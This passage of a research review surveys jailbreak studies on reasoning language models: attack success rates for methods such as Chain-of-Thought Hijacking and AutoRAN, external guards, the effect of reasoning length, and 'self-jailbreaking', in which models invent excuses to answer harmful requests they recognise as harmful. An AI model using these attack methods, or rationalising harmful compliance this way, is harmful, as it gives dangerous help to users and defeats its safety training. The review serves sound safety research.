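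Those instructions can matter even if they have nothing to do with safety. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), Park, Kim and colleagues kept three older attacks fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Their prompts gave the model a personality, such as a conscientious one. On Llama 2 7B, one attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58%. On Llama 3.1 8B, another's fell from 54% to 2%. Harmful requests without an attack failed under every prompt, so testing plain requests would not have revealed the difference. All seven models were chat models, and it is unclear how far the result applies to reasoning models.

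Finally, results vary when other researchers re-implement an attack, because they depend on small choices about how to run the model and judge its replies. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) addresses this problem with a system for reproducing published attacks. In *Capability-Routed Guard*, Liu, Wu and Sakuma (2026) re-ran several reasoning-based attacks to test a defence. Their figures for unprotected models can be compared with earlier ones for the same attack, model and benchmark.

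| Attack on HarmBench | Model | One run | Another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousetrap | o4-mini | Liang and colleagues: 26% | Zhao and colleagues: 25% |
| Mousetrap | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Zhao and colleagues: 44% | Liu and colleagues: 78% |
| AutoRAN | o4-mini | Liang and colleagues: 86–100%, depending on the judge | Zhao and colleagues: 47% |
| AutoRAN | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Zhao and colleagues: 69% | Liu and colleagues: 57% |
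| Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Zhao and colleagues: 99% | Liu and colleagues: 100% |

With 100 requests, chance can easily move a rate near 50% up or down by ten points. That could explain the difference between AutoRAN's 69% and 57%, but not between Mousetrap's 44% and 78%. AutoRAN's rate on o4-mini was roughly twice as high when its inventors ran it as when another team did, perhaps because researchers have less reason to tune a rival's attack than their own. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking is the only attack here whose very high rate a second team reproduced, so it is the best evidence that reasoning models from 2025 had a serious weakness of this kind.

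### Measurements from 2026

Newer models do better in broad tests, though these use different attacks. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Other AI models ran the attacks. A reply counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

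| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search that adapts to replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| A single attempt at persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not tested |

None of these attacks targets the chain of thought, so the low rates don't show how the same models would respond to Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, and comparing 8.8% with 94% would exaggerate the progress since 2025. The strict panel also lowers the rates. If one judge out of five had been enough, the combined rate for search and persuasion on Opus 4.8 would have been 10.4% instead of 5.8%. If all five had been required, it would have been 1.4%.

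Fable 5 leads in the search results largely because it often didn't answer. Across search and persuasion together, it gave a non-empty reply to only 56% of prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the prompts each model answered, search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Persuasion success rates among answered prompts still differed sharply, at 0.7% for Fable 5, 3.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

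Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three, so robustness did not improve with every release. But Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, and a stronger attacker could have widened the gap. The panel also reviewed only replies a first judge had flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

Franco read a sample of the successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth of the replies opened with a refusal or a cautious, educational framing, then gave the harmful content. A keyword judge would miss many of these successes, so keyword matching can understate attack success on newer models as well as overstate it on older ones.

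*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from a consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems, measured the average effect of many fixed attacks instead of searching for one that works. It applied eleven types of single-message attack to 264 requests on eight open-weight models. Unsafe replies rose from 11.1% without an attack to 18.7% with one. The increase averaged about 21 percentage points on the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. These three may have recognised the attacks or misunderstood the altered requests.

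The benchmark's judge is too inaccurate to detect small differences reliably. On a set of human-labelled replies, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe replies would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% for any model. The labelled replies must have been harder to judge than most, so the judge's accuracy on the rest is uncertain.

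The same kinds of attack still work in both studies. In the MLCommons results, role-play attacks produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encodings, small wording changes and direct instructions to ignore the rules were between 12.0% and 14.9%, close to the rate with no attack.

A successful jailbreak is also more dangerous if it leaves the model's abilities intact. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models on five benchmarks under 28 jailbreaks. The smaller Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%. Performance fell more on reasoning tasks than on factual recall. These results support the worry, raised by Ngo and colleagues' argument, that a more capable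 reasoning model does more harm when its safety training fails.

### Guards outside the model

A company can also try to stop these attacks without retraining the model. Filters that read only the user's message do poorly against hidden requests, because the message may contain nothing openly harmful. The best of five such safeguards lowered the average success rate of Lin and colleagues' attack by 6.3 percentage points.

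Liu and colleagues published a more elaborate guard in August 2026. A separate model works out what the user is really asking for, without treating any reasoning or rules in the prompt as instructions, and rates the risk. It then blocks the request or passes a cleaned version to the main model, with a smaller reasoning budget in doubtful cases. Afterwards it checks that the reply matches the task it identified. Liu and colleagues also tested two further attacks, SEAL, which uses layers of encoding, and FicDetail, which uses detailed fiction. These are the success rates for HarmBench requests on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

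| Attack | No guard | Llama Guard 3 | Liu and colleagues' guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | 100% | 98% | 12% |
| SEAL | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| FicDetail | 97% | 12% | 0% |
| Mousetrap | 78% | 67% | 0% |
| AutoRAN | 57% | 34% | 2% |

No attack succeeded on more than 15% of requests across two benchmarks and two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The final check on the reply accounted for much of this protection. Without it, Chain-of-Thought Hijacking succeeded 26% of the time on Gemini instead of 12%.

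The guard raised o4-mini's refusal rate on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous from 4.8% to 8.8%, and Gemini's by less than one percentage point. An attack success rate of 12% is also still high enough to be useful to a determined attacker. Liu and colleagues tested one attack whose author knew how the guard worked. More prompts got past the first stage, but the check on the replies caught them and the success rate didn't change. This is encouraging, but it covers only one attack on one model, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the guard would withstand every adaptive attack.

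Adding safety instructions to the system prompt is much simpler. Liang and colleagues wrote such instructions with full knowledge of AutoRAN, and the attack's success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 96% to 8%. But the model also refused more harmless requests, 22.1% instead of 9.6%.

These defences leave the model's weights unchanged. Their success shows that another model, or the same model with better instructions, can often recognise the harm in jailbreak prompts that would otherwise succeed. It doesn't show whether the original training reward ranked the replies correctly.

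### What the reward account predicts

If Xie and colleagues' account is right, adding the missing kind of prompt to safety training should make an attack succeed less often. Liang and colleagues tried something close to this. They updated a reward model with examples of successful AutoRAN attacks and used it to train Qwen3-8B further. For comparison, they trained another copy on the harmful requests without the attack.

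| Further training | Success of plain requests | Success of AutoRAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 100% |
| On the original requests | 11% | 76% |
| On AutoRAN's prompts | 4% | 8% |

Both copies received extra safety training, so most of the improvement came from including the right kind of prompt. But when Liang and colleagues trained a model on four styles of the attack, with twice as many examples, the attack succeeded 6% to 10% of the time in those styles and 86% to 92% of the time in four new ones. The model had learned to refuse particular framings without learning to recognise the harm they had in common.

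Both results fit the idea that missing training prompts cause these jailbreaks. They fit mismatched generalization equally well, and that explanation doesn't involve rewards. The experiment also changed the reward model and the training prompts together, so it can't show whether the old reward model would have ranked the replies wrongly or the language model had generalized badly from a sound reward model.

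The weakness of fixed disguises in 2026 has a similar explanation, since encodings are well known and developers have had years to include them in safety data. In principle the account could also explain why Fable 5.1 resisted persuasion less well than Fable 5 but was harder to attack on child safety, since its training may have covered child safety better and persuasion worse. Only Anthropic could check this, and without a check the account would fit an improvement and a decline equally well.

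The attack studies give little support to Lin and colleagues' narrower claim about answer-only rewards. If the claim is right, models with safety rewards on their reasoning should resist attacks better. DeepSeek-R1 did resist Lin and colleagues' attack better than DeepSeek-V3, but it answered 79.2% of Kuo and colleagues' requests with no attack. Scoring its reasoning for safety was evidently not enough, though the studies include no version of the model trained without that score.

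Liang and colleagues come closest to measuring what the reward account describes. They took two 48-token openings from Qwen3-8B's chains of thought: one written in response to a plain harmful request, in which the model considers safety, and one written under attack, in which it starts on the task. They measured how likely each opening was given the plain request and given the attack, averaged over ten requests.

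| Opening of the chain of thought | Log-probability per token, plain request | Log-probability per token, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Considers safety | −0.85 | −2.50 |
| Starts on the task | −3.74 | −0.89 |

Over 48 tokens, the log-odds of the safety opening fell from about +139 to −78. Some fall was guaranteed, because each opening came from the condition in which the model had written it. Even so, the attack clearly changed the reasoning from its first sentences, before the model had started on the harmful task.

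Calculating ReGap also requires the reference model's log-odds, which the experiment doesn't supply. These might have fallen too, because imitated reasoning could make the task opening the natural continuation for any language model. If they fell by 217 as well, ReGap would be unchanged, and the jailbreak would succeed as Case 3 describes, because the reward was too weak for the prompt. If they hardly moved, ReGap would have fallen by nearly 217, as Xie and colleagues would expect. Researchers could estimate the missing term using the public pretrained version of Qwen3-8B, although a raw pretrained model is not the ideal reference for a reasoning model.

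## Comparisons of short and long reasoning

A longer chain of thought gives a model more chance to recognise that a request is harmful, but also more chance to drift into carrying it out. Researchers can better test which effect is larger by varying the reasoning within a single model. Comparing different models can't show this, because they also differ in many other ways. Researchers have varied the reasoning by switching a thinking mode on and off, changing an effort setting, cutting the chain short or forcing it to continue, and writing prompts that lead to longer reasoning.

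### Evidence that more reasoning protects

The best-known evidence that longer reasoning protects models against attacks comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation o1-preview and o1-mini spent on reasoning before answering. They did not train the models against the attacks or warn the models about them.

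Most of the tasks Zaremba and colleagues used had one clearly correct outcome. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked block of text in which an attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. With enough compute, the attack success rate fell towards zero on most of these tasks. It sometimes rose at first, which they attribute to the model initially having too little compute to follow the attacker's pattern.

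These tasks test resistance to misleading instructions, not refusal. Results on harmful requests were mixed. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 requests with 35 known jailbreaks and averaged the scores of the worst tenth of replies to each request. This average improved almost steadily with compute. But an AI attacker that could revise its prompt up to 25 times succeeded within a few attempts at every compute level. They attribute this to the grading. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request, so a reply could comply with OpenAI's policy and still count as a success for the attacker. If they are right, this test could not have shown a benefit from extra reasoning.

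The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five compute levels, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Compute level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
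| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

An attempt had roughly a 9% chance of success at the lowest reasoning level and 4% at the highest. The middle column probably exaggerates the benefit of more reasoning, because the lowest level was tested on prompts that had already succeeded against more reasoning, while the highest was tested on prompts that had succeeded against less.

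More reasoning also helped when the model had to infer a harmful aim from scattered fragments. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* varied the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. With only the fragments in the prompt, 72% of replies were safe at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. When 64,000 tokens of text surrounded the fragments, the figures were 12%, 40% and 63%. For the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, with 16,000 tokens of text, the researchers used the chains of thought to classify the unsafe replies:

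| Effort | Safe | Did not recognise the harm | Warned of harm but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the model recognising the harm more often. One would expect this if the model has to work out what the request means before refusing it, and low effort leaves too little reasoning to do both.

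### Evidence that more reasoning harms

*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026; first posted in August 2025) found the opposite with four attacks that predate reasoning models. Yang could switch thinking on and off in six of the nine models tested: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and two closed models, Qwen-Plus and Doubao. Thinking raised the attack success rate in 41 of 48 comparisons, lowered it in four and made no difference in three. On Qwen3-8B with AdvBench requests, thinking raised the success rate of the most effective attack from 22.9% to 40.2%, and the rates of the other three from below 1% to between 2.1% and 9.2%.

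The remaining comparisons are less informative because they are between separately trained models, so the differences could come from training instead of thinking. Two models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 cannot turn thinking off, so Yang used separate chat models as the non-thinking baseline. The third closed comparison was between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

The main result also has problems. The most effective attack has almost identical success rates on AdvBench and HarmBench for all four Qwen3 models, in both modes, which suggests a copying error. With one set of these results left out, 37 of the remaining 44 comparisons still show an increase. More seriously, an example in the judges' instructions includes a chain of thought as part of the answer. If the judges also read the models' chains of thought, they may have counted harmful reasoning before a safe answer as a successful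 attack, which could happen only in thinking mode.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) avoided this problem in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* by judging only the final answer. Their study is the closest to a large replication. They gave four open-weight models 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts that models often refuse. They sampled 32 replies to each prompt with thinking and 32 without. The majority outcome was the same with and without thinking for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set. When thinking changed the outcome, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. Thinking therefore changed how readily the models answered but did not make them better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

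*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also reports lower safety rates with thinking on for two models. Qwen3-8B's rate was 52.0% with thinking and 75.6% without it, and Pangu-Embedded-7B's was 75.0% with thinking and 99.8% without it.

The largest effect comes from a small pilot that Zhao and colleagues ran before developing Chain-of-Thought Hijacking. They gave 100 HarmBench requests to s1-32B, an open model fine-tuned on 1,000 worked solutions to hard problems. It complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning down to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned naturally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged long step-by-step reasoning. These differences are too large to be due to chance. But the last condition also changed the prompt, and asking for thorough step-by-step work may itself make a model more likely to comply.

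### Awareness of harm

Yang also reports that about 80% of the harmful replies contained phrases suggesting that the model knew the request was harmful, and about a third mentioned educational purposes. The 80% figure is probably much too high, because Yang searched for a long list of phrases that included "illegal" and "unethical" but also "never", "must" and "is not", which are likely to appear in any long text.

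The classification of GPT-OSS-20B's replies is better evidence. The model warned of the harm in 22% of its unsafe replies at low reasoning effort, 45% at medium and 43% at high. Extra reasoning removed many failures where the model did not recognise the harm, so in a larger share of the remaining failures it recognised the harm and complied anyway. More reasoning of the same kind may do little to prevent these, because the model had already recognised the harm.

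### What the extra reasoning is about

In OpenAI's arithmetic task, the prompt included the instruction to ignore the marked text, so further reasoning gave the model more chances to apply it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same contrast between tasks on 12 open models. They set the reasoning length at values from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting the reasoning off or making it continue as needed. When the prompt explicitly told the models not to follow planted instructions, longer reasoning raised one model's resistance to them from about 35% to 75%. On harmful requests, where the models had to rely on their safety training, refusals hardly changed. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every length.

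That last result appears to conflict with the others on Qwen3-8B. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues used plain requests, while Ri and colleagues used mostly jailbreaks. Another is that the start of the reasoning may matter most, and even the shortest chains in Wu and colleagues' tests had 100 tokens. Ri and colleagues kept the first 20% of a chain of thought and sampled several continuations, which nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. They also found that switches within a chain between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance had no statistically significant effect on the final answer in 71% to 92% of cases, depending on the model.

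The way the reasoning opens can matter a great deal. Yang started it with a short statement that the model would first check whether the request was safe and refuse if it was not. On Qwen3-8B, this cut every attack's success rate to 0.6% or less with thinking still on, so thinking mode itself was not the problem. But Yang did not report how many harmless requests the models then refused. Ri and colleagues tested a similar but milder opening, which lowered Olmo's compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised its refusal of harmless ones from 21.2% to 49.1%.

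Wei and colleagues, who developed the RAPO training method, found that safety-related text made up a larger share of the reasoning in refusals than in successful jailbreaks. This correlation doesn't show that the safety-related text caused the refusals, since a model that is about to refuse will naturally write more about safety.

Reasoning about safety does not always help. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested Gemini, Claude and GPT models whose only task was to decide whether a prompt was an attack. Every model scored worse with thinking on, using a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Gemini and Claude had only 1,024 tokens for thinking, and GPT ran at low effort, so the result may not hold for longer reasoning.

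### Training to reason about safety

OpenAI's models, which the company trains to reason about its safety rules (deliberative alignment), showed the clearest gains on harmful requests. This training could explain why GPT-OSS-20B refused more with thinking on while the other three models in Ri and colleagues' study complied more. But these models also differ in size, data and developer, and no study here compares versions of one model that differ only in this training. Wu and colleagues included models from STAR-1, which learned to imitate safe chains of thought, but reported no clear gain on harmful requests from longer reasoning in any model.

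Training of this kind also seems to offer little protection once an attack controls what the reasoning is about. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested attacks on the reasoning of GPT-OSS models and found similar success rates at low, medium and high effort. Zhao and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5-mini under Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, and the attack succeeded on 36 of 50 requests (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low and 34 (68%) at high. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance, so the test rules out a dramatic benefit from higher effort but not a modest one. The attack fills the chain of thought with harmless puzzle-solving, and higher effort may simply have produced more of it.

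### Length as a setting and length as a symptom

OpenAI's study has an apparent contradiction that helps explain the others. Higher compute settings generally made attacks less successful. But within every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often when the chain of thought was among the longest 5% than when it was of median length. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops.

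Both can be true. Suppose an attack confuses the model on one prompt in ten, and a confused model writes twice as much and gives a harmful answer half the time. The longest chains will then be the most likely to end in harmful answers, even if raising the setting makes the model less likely to be confused. Yang's finding that harmful replies had longer chains of thought therefore doesn't show that length caused the harm. Complying may also lengthen the chain, because the model plans its answer there.

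Controlling the length directly avoids this problem, but a chain that researchers cut short or force to continue may be unlike anything from training. *SafeChain* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 models were safer than normal with no thinking, less thinking or more thinking, and safest with no thinking. If length alone determined safety, shortening and lengthening the chain should not both have helped. Interrupting the usual pattern of reasoning may have mattered as much as the number of tokens. Ri and colleagues also forced their models to continue past the chain's natural end and found little further change.

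Longer chains are a clearer risk when users can read them. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the answer, safety on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the limit rose. Some decline is almost inevitable. If each 100 tokens had an independent 1% chance of containing something unsafe, a 16,000-token chain would have an 80% chance of containing it. A study whose judge reads the chain of thought will therefore tend to find that longer reasoning is less safe, even if the answers are no worse.

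### What the reward account predicts

Xie and colleagues' account has no term for the length of reasoning, but it implies that the effect of reasoning on safety depends on the text it leads to. Reasoning should help if it leads to text on which safety training produced the right ranking, as when the model restates a disguised request plainly, and do harm if it leads to text that safety training did not cover, such as thousands of tokens of puzzle-solving followed by a harmful request. The studies broadly fit this pattern.

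Comparisons of short and long reasoning fit rival explanations, including mismatched generalization, just as well as they fit reward misspecification. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* offers another explanation, coverage, in which reasoning helps to the extent that a model can understand an unfamiliar input through familiar parts. Competing objectives also fit, because an unfinished harmful task puts pressure on the model to complete it.

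Switching thinking on changes neither a model's weights nor the reward it was trained on, so a faulty training reward cannot by itself explain why the model behaves differently with thinking on and off. The text of the reasoning has to be part of the explanation. A reasoning model's ReGap also depends on the chains that lead to each answer. Suppose s1-32B's compliance rates in the pilot were its probabilities of complying with a single request, and it otherwise refused. Its log-odds of refusing would be +0.99 with minimal reasoning, −0.04 with natural reasoning and −1.39 with extended reasoning. If the reference model's log-odds stayed the same, ReGap would fall by 2.4 from minimal to extended reasoning without any retraining. A ReGap for a reasoning model therefore means little unless the researcher also states how much the model was allowed to reason.

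The results count somewhat against Lin and colleagues' emphasis on answer-only rewards. For GPT-5, OpenAI taught safety reasoning through examples and then rewarded only the final response. If OpenAI trained GPT-OSS similarly, longer reasoning can make a model safer without a safety reward on that reasoning. But the examples did include reasoning, so the results don't support leaving it out of training altogether.

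Olmo-3-7B-Think would suit a sharper test because the Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints from several stages of its training, which could serve as reference models. Researchers could stop the same chains of thought at several points and measure the log-odds of refusing under the final model and an earlier checkpoint. This would show whether ReGap drops below zero as the reasoning gets longer, as Xie and colleagues would expect, or holds steady while both models' log-odds fall together.

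## Training experiments: changing what is rewarded

Switching a model's thinking on and off doesn't change its weights, so it can't show how training affects safety. Experiments that change the training and then count harmful replies come closer to testing the cause. But most of these experiments used training on mathematics, science or code that didn't include safety, and few changed a reward that scored safety.

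### Safety loss after reasoning training

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model the StrongREJECT requests with no attack, and GPT-5 judged the answers without seeing the reasoning. The reasoning models gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of the requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the corresponding models without reasoning training.

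The judge rated each answer from 1 to 5, and anything above 1 counted as harmful. A 2 can mean vague guidance or a single useful detail, so the harmfulness rates include some fairly harmless answers. But in a hand-checked sample of harmful cases from one model, s1.1-7B, about 90% got a 3, which means an accurate outline with some specific details.

Only some of the nine comparisons measure a loss of safety. DeepSeek trained its small distilled models, which imitate R1, from pretrained versions of Qwen and Llama, so they never had the safety training of the chat versions. The s1.1 models are a better test because they started from Qwen2.5-Instruct, a chat model that already refused harmful requests. After training on 1,000 worked solutions to science problems and puzzles, s1.1-7B answered 80.2% of the harmful requests.

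Yong and Bach use the term "self-jailbreaking" for a pattern in which a reasoning model's chain of thought justifies complying with a harmful request that contains no attack. The chain of thought might include an assumption, with no basis in the prompt, that the user is a researcher, that the question is hypothetical or that some legal exception applies. They searched the s1.1 training data for typical phrases of this kind and found none, so the models had not simply copied the pattern.

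Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, followed at least one self-jailbreaking sentence. GPT-5 identified these sentences. In a test on 250 hand-labelled chains, it caught 93% of the chains that contained one. Many harmful answers therefore came without a self-jailbreaking sentence, and Yong and Bach accept that other mechanisms must explain them.

The models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, the models labelled 95% to 99% unsafe. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought also acknowledged that the request was harmful or illegal. This second figure is weaker evidence because it is partly circular: the instructions to GPT-5 defined self-jailbreaking as rationalising a request that the model clearly understands to be harmful. The classification test avoids this problem,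 but asking a model directly about safety prompts it to consider harm it might otherwise overlook.

### Compliance and perceived harm

To see what had changed inside s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach looked at its activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They first gave the original Qwen model 100 safety-related questions with pairs of opposite instructions, such as to always help or always decline. The difference between its average activations in the two conditions was the "compliance" direction. They found a "perceived harm" direction the same way, using instructions to treat every request as harmful or every request as harmless. They could then measure how far s1.1-7B's activations lay along each direction at any point in a reply.

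s1.1-7B already scored strongly positive for compliance on the StrongREJECT requests at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, while the original Qwen model scored strongly negative. Training on science problems had therefore made the model more inclined to comply before it wrote any justification for doing so.

The excuses had a further effect. In 102 hand-checked cases, Yong and Bach stopped the chain of thought at self-jailbreaking sentences, kept the preceding text the same, and regenerated each sentence until GPT-5 no longer classed it as self-jailbreaking.

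| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Regenerated | −0.2 | +0.1 |

After a self-jailbreaking sentence, pushing the activations towards perceived harm or away from compliance made the model refuse more often, which is good evidence that both directions affect the answer. The table is less surprising, since any model that understands a sentence about writing a story should rate the request as less harmful after reading it. Changing only the sentence and counting how often the final answer becomes a refusal would measure the sentences' effect more directly.

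The perceived-harm score also depends on the direction used to calculate it. Before reasoning began, both models appeared to represent the StrongREJECT requests as safe when the direction came from the model's responses, but as unsafe when it came from the prompts. In the chain that Yong and Bach examined both ways, the score dropped after self-jailbreaking sentences with either direction, so the drop is more reliable than the starting level.

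### Effects beyond harmful requests

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with chat models of the same size on a wider range of behaviour. The average safety score on harmful requests was 80% for the chat models and 20% for DeepSeek's distilled models. Reasoning models did better on some of the other measures and worse on others. The table gives two of these results for models based on Qwen2.5. The toxicity score, out of 100, measures how toxic a model's continuations of offensive text were under neutral instructions. The leak rate is how often a model disclosed someone's personal details after seeing three examples of refusals to do so.

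| Measure | Size | Chat model | s1.1 | DeepSeek distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.5B | 11.9 | 40.4 | 23.3 |
| Toxicity | 7B | 32.6 | 41.2 | 15.7 |
| Toxicity | 14B | 27.4 | 44.3 | 22.4 |
| Leak rate | 1.5B | 42.2% | 88.0% | 4.6% |
| Leak rate | 7B | 9.9% | 84.7% | 12.1% |
| Leak rate | 14B | 42.7% | 75.5% | 1.7% |

The s1.1 models did worse than the chat models in all six comparisons, but the distilled models did better in four. Results on stereotyping were also mixed. Under instructions to ignore content rules, the distilled 1.5B model produced stereotyped replies 25% of the time, compared with 6% for the chat model. When the instructions also named a group to dislike, Llama 3.1 8B produced them 79% of the time, compared with 22% for its distilled counterpart. Learning to write long chains of thought therefore has no uniform effect on safety, and the content of the training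 examples probably matters a great deal.

Kini and colleagues suggest that the regressions come from drift, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the reasoning model from the chat model. On the toxicity prompts, the divergence was 474 for s1.1-1.5B and 357 for the distilled 1.5B model, whereas ordinary chat training had moved the pretrained model by only 23.

These values are hard to interpret because reasoning models write so much. The divergence for a chain of thought $z$ and an answer $y$ together is the sum of two parts:

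$$\mathrm{KL}_{z,y}=\mathrm{KL}_{z}+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathrm{KL}_{y\mid z}\big]$$

The first part is the change in the reasoning, and the second is the average change in the answer given that reasoning. A divergence of 0.4 per token over 1,000 tokens of reasoning adds up to 400, even if the model answers exactly as before when given the same reasoning. Drift also measures only the size of the change, so it doesn't show whether training moved the model towards harmful replies or away from them.

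The model that drifted furthest, s1.1-1.5B, also became worse at mathematics. It scored 42.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 49.8% for the chat model it started from. Its training seems to have damaged it in general, and its lapses in safety may be part of that.

### Adding safety examples

As a simple remedy, Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen model on the same 1,000 problems plus 50 safety reasoning examples from the STAR-1 dataset. Each example contains a chain of thought about which policy a request breaks and why, followed by a refusal. They did the same with a Llama 3 8B model. The table gives the attack success rates before and after, including for three published attacks applied to the StrongREJECT requests.

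| Test | Qwen, problems only | Qwen, with 50 safety examples | Llama, problems only | Llama, with 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, no attack | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| StrongREJECT, three attacks | 85.4–92.1% | 14.3–16.8% | 87.2–93.8% | 14.4–17.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The Qwen version refused more than 95% of the plain requests, and its scores on mathematics and science tests did not drop. Yong and Bach mixed in the safety examples from the start, so the result shows that 50 examples can keep a model refusing, but not that 50 would repair a model that has already stopped.

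After retraining, the model still self-jailbroke in about 37% of the reasoning chains that led to safe answers, but it refused anyway, and its compliance score at the end of the prompt was lower. A self-jailbreaking sentence is therefore not enough to produce a harmful answer. It isn't necessary either, since many harmful answers had no such sentence. The model's underlying tendency to comply seems to matter more than whether it self-jailbreaks.

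The remaining failures under attack suggest that the kind of example matters more than the number. For Llama, training on the full set of 1,000 STAR-1 examples lowered the WildJailbreak rate only from 24.6% to 21.4%. Peng and colleagues' method, which trains models to recover from flawed reasoning, lowered it to 11.3%. The training procedures differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. It is consistent with an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which training on an attack's own prompts protected a model far better than training on plain requests.

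### Deliberative alignment

The STAR-1 examples follow an approach that OpenAI developed for its o-series models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the training in four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives a model safety-related prompts together with the text of the relevant policy. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A judge model that also has the policy filters the results.
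3. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model to imitate the remaining chains and answers. The model has to recall the policy because it can no longer read it.
4. In reinforcement learning, the same judge supplies a reward for the model's replies, still with access to the policy.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify whether the judge in the fourth step reads the chain of thought. If the judge scored only the final response, as in GPT-5's training, deliberative alignment taught o1 safe reasoning through examples and then rewarded only its answers.

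In older methods, developers use written policies to label or rank replies, and the model trains only on the results. It has to infer the rule from examples, so it can fail on cases they don't cover. Suppose the publisher of the detective novel trains its chatbot on 500 refusals to name the murderer, all in reply to direct questions. The chatbot may learn only to refuse direct questions. If it has learned the rule that it must not reveal the murderer, it can also apply it to an indirect question, such as one about railway timetables. In OpenAI's example, o1 decodes an encoded request for help in avoiding the police, checks it against the policy and refuses.

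OpenAI reports that o1 resisted the StrongREJECT jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while also doing well at not refusing harmless prompts. Those models differ from o1 in many ways besides safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training. The H-CoT attack still succeeded against o1 nearly every time.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied an open version of the method by training six small chat models to imitate the safety reasoning of seven teacher models. A larger or safer teacher did not always produce a safer student. When they sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had produced an unsafe reply on the first try got safe replies more than half the time. The students had learned to reason about safety but did not apply that reasoning consistently.

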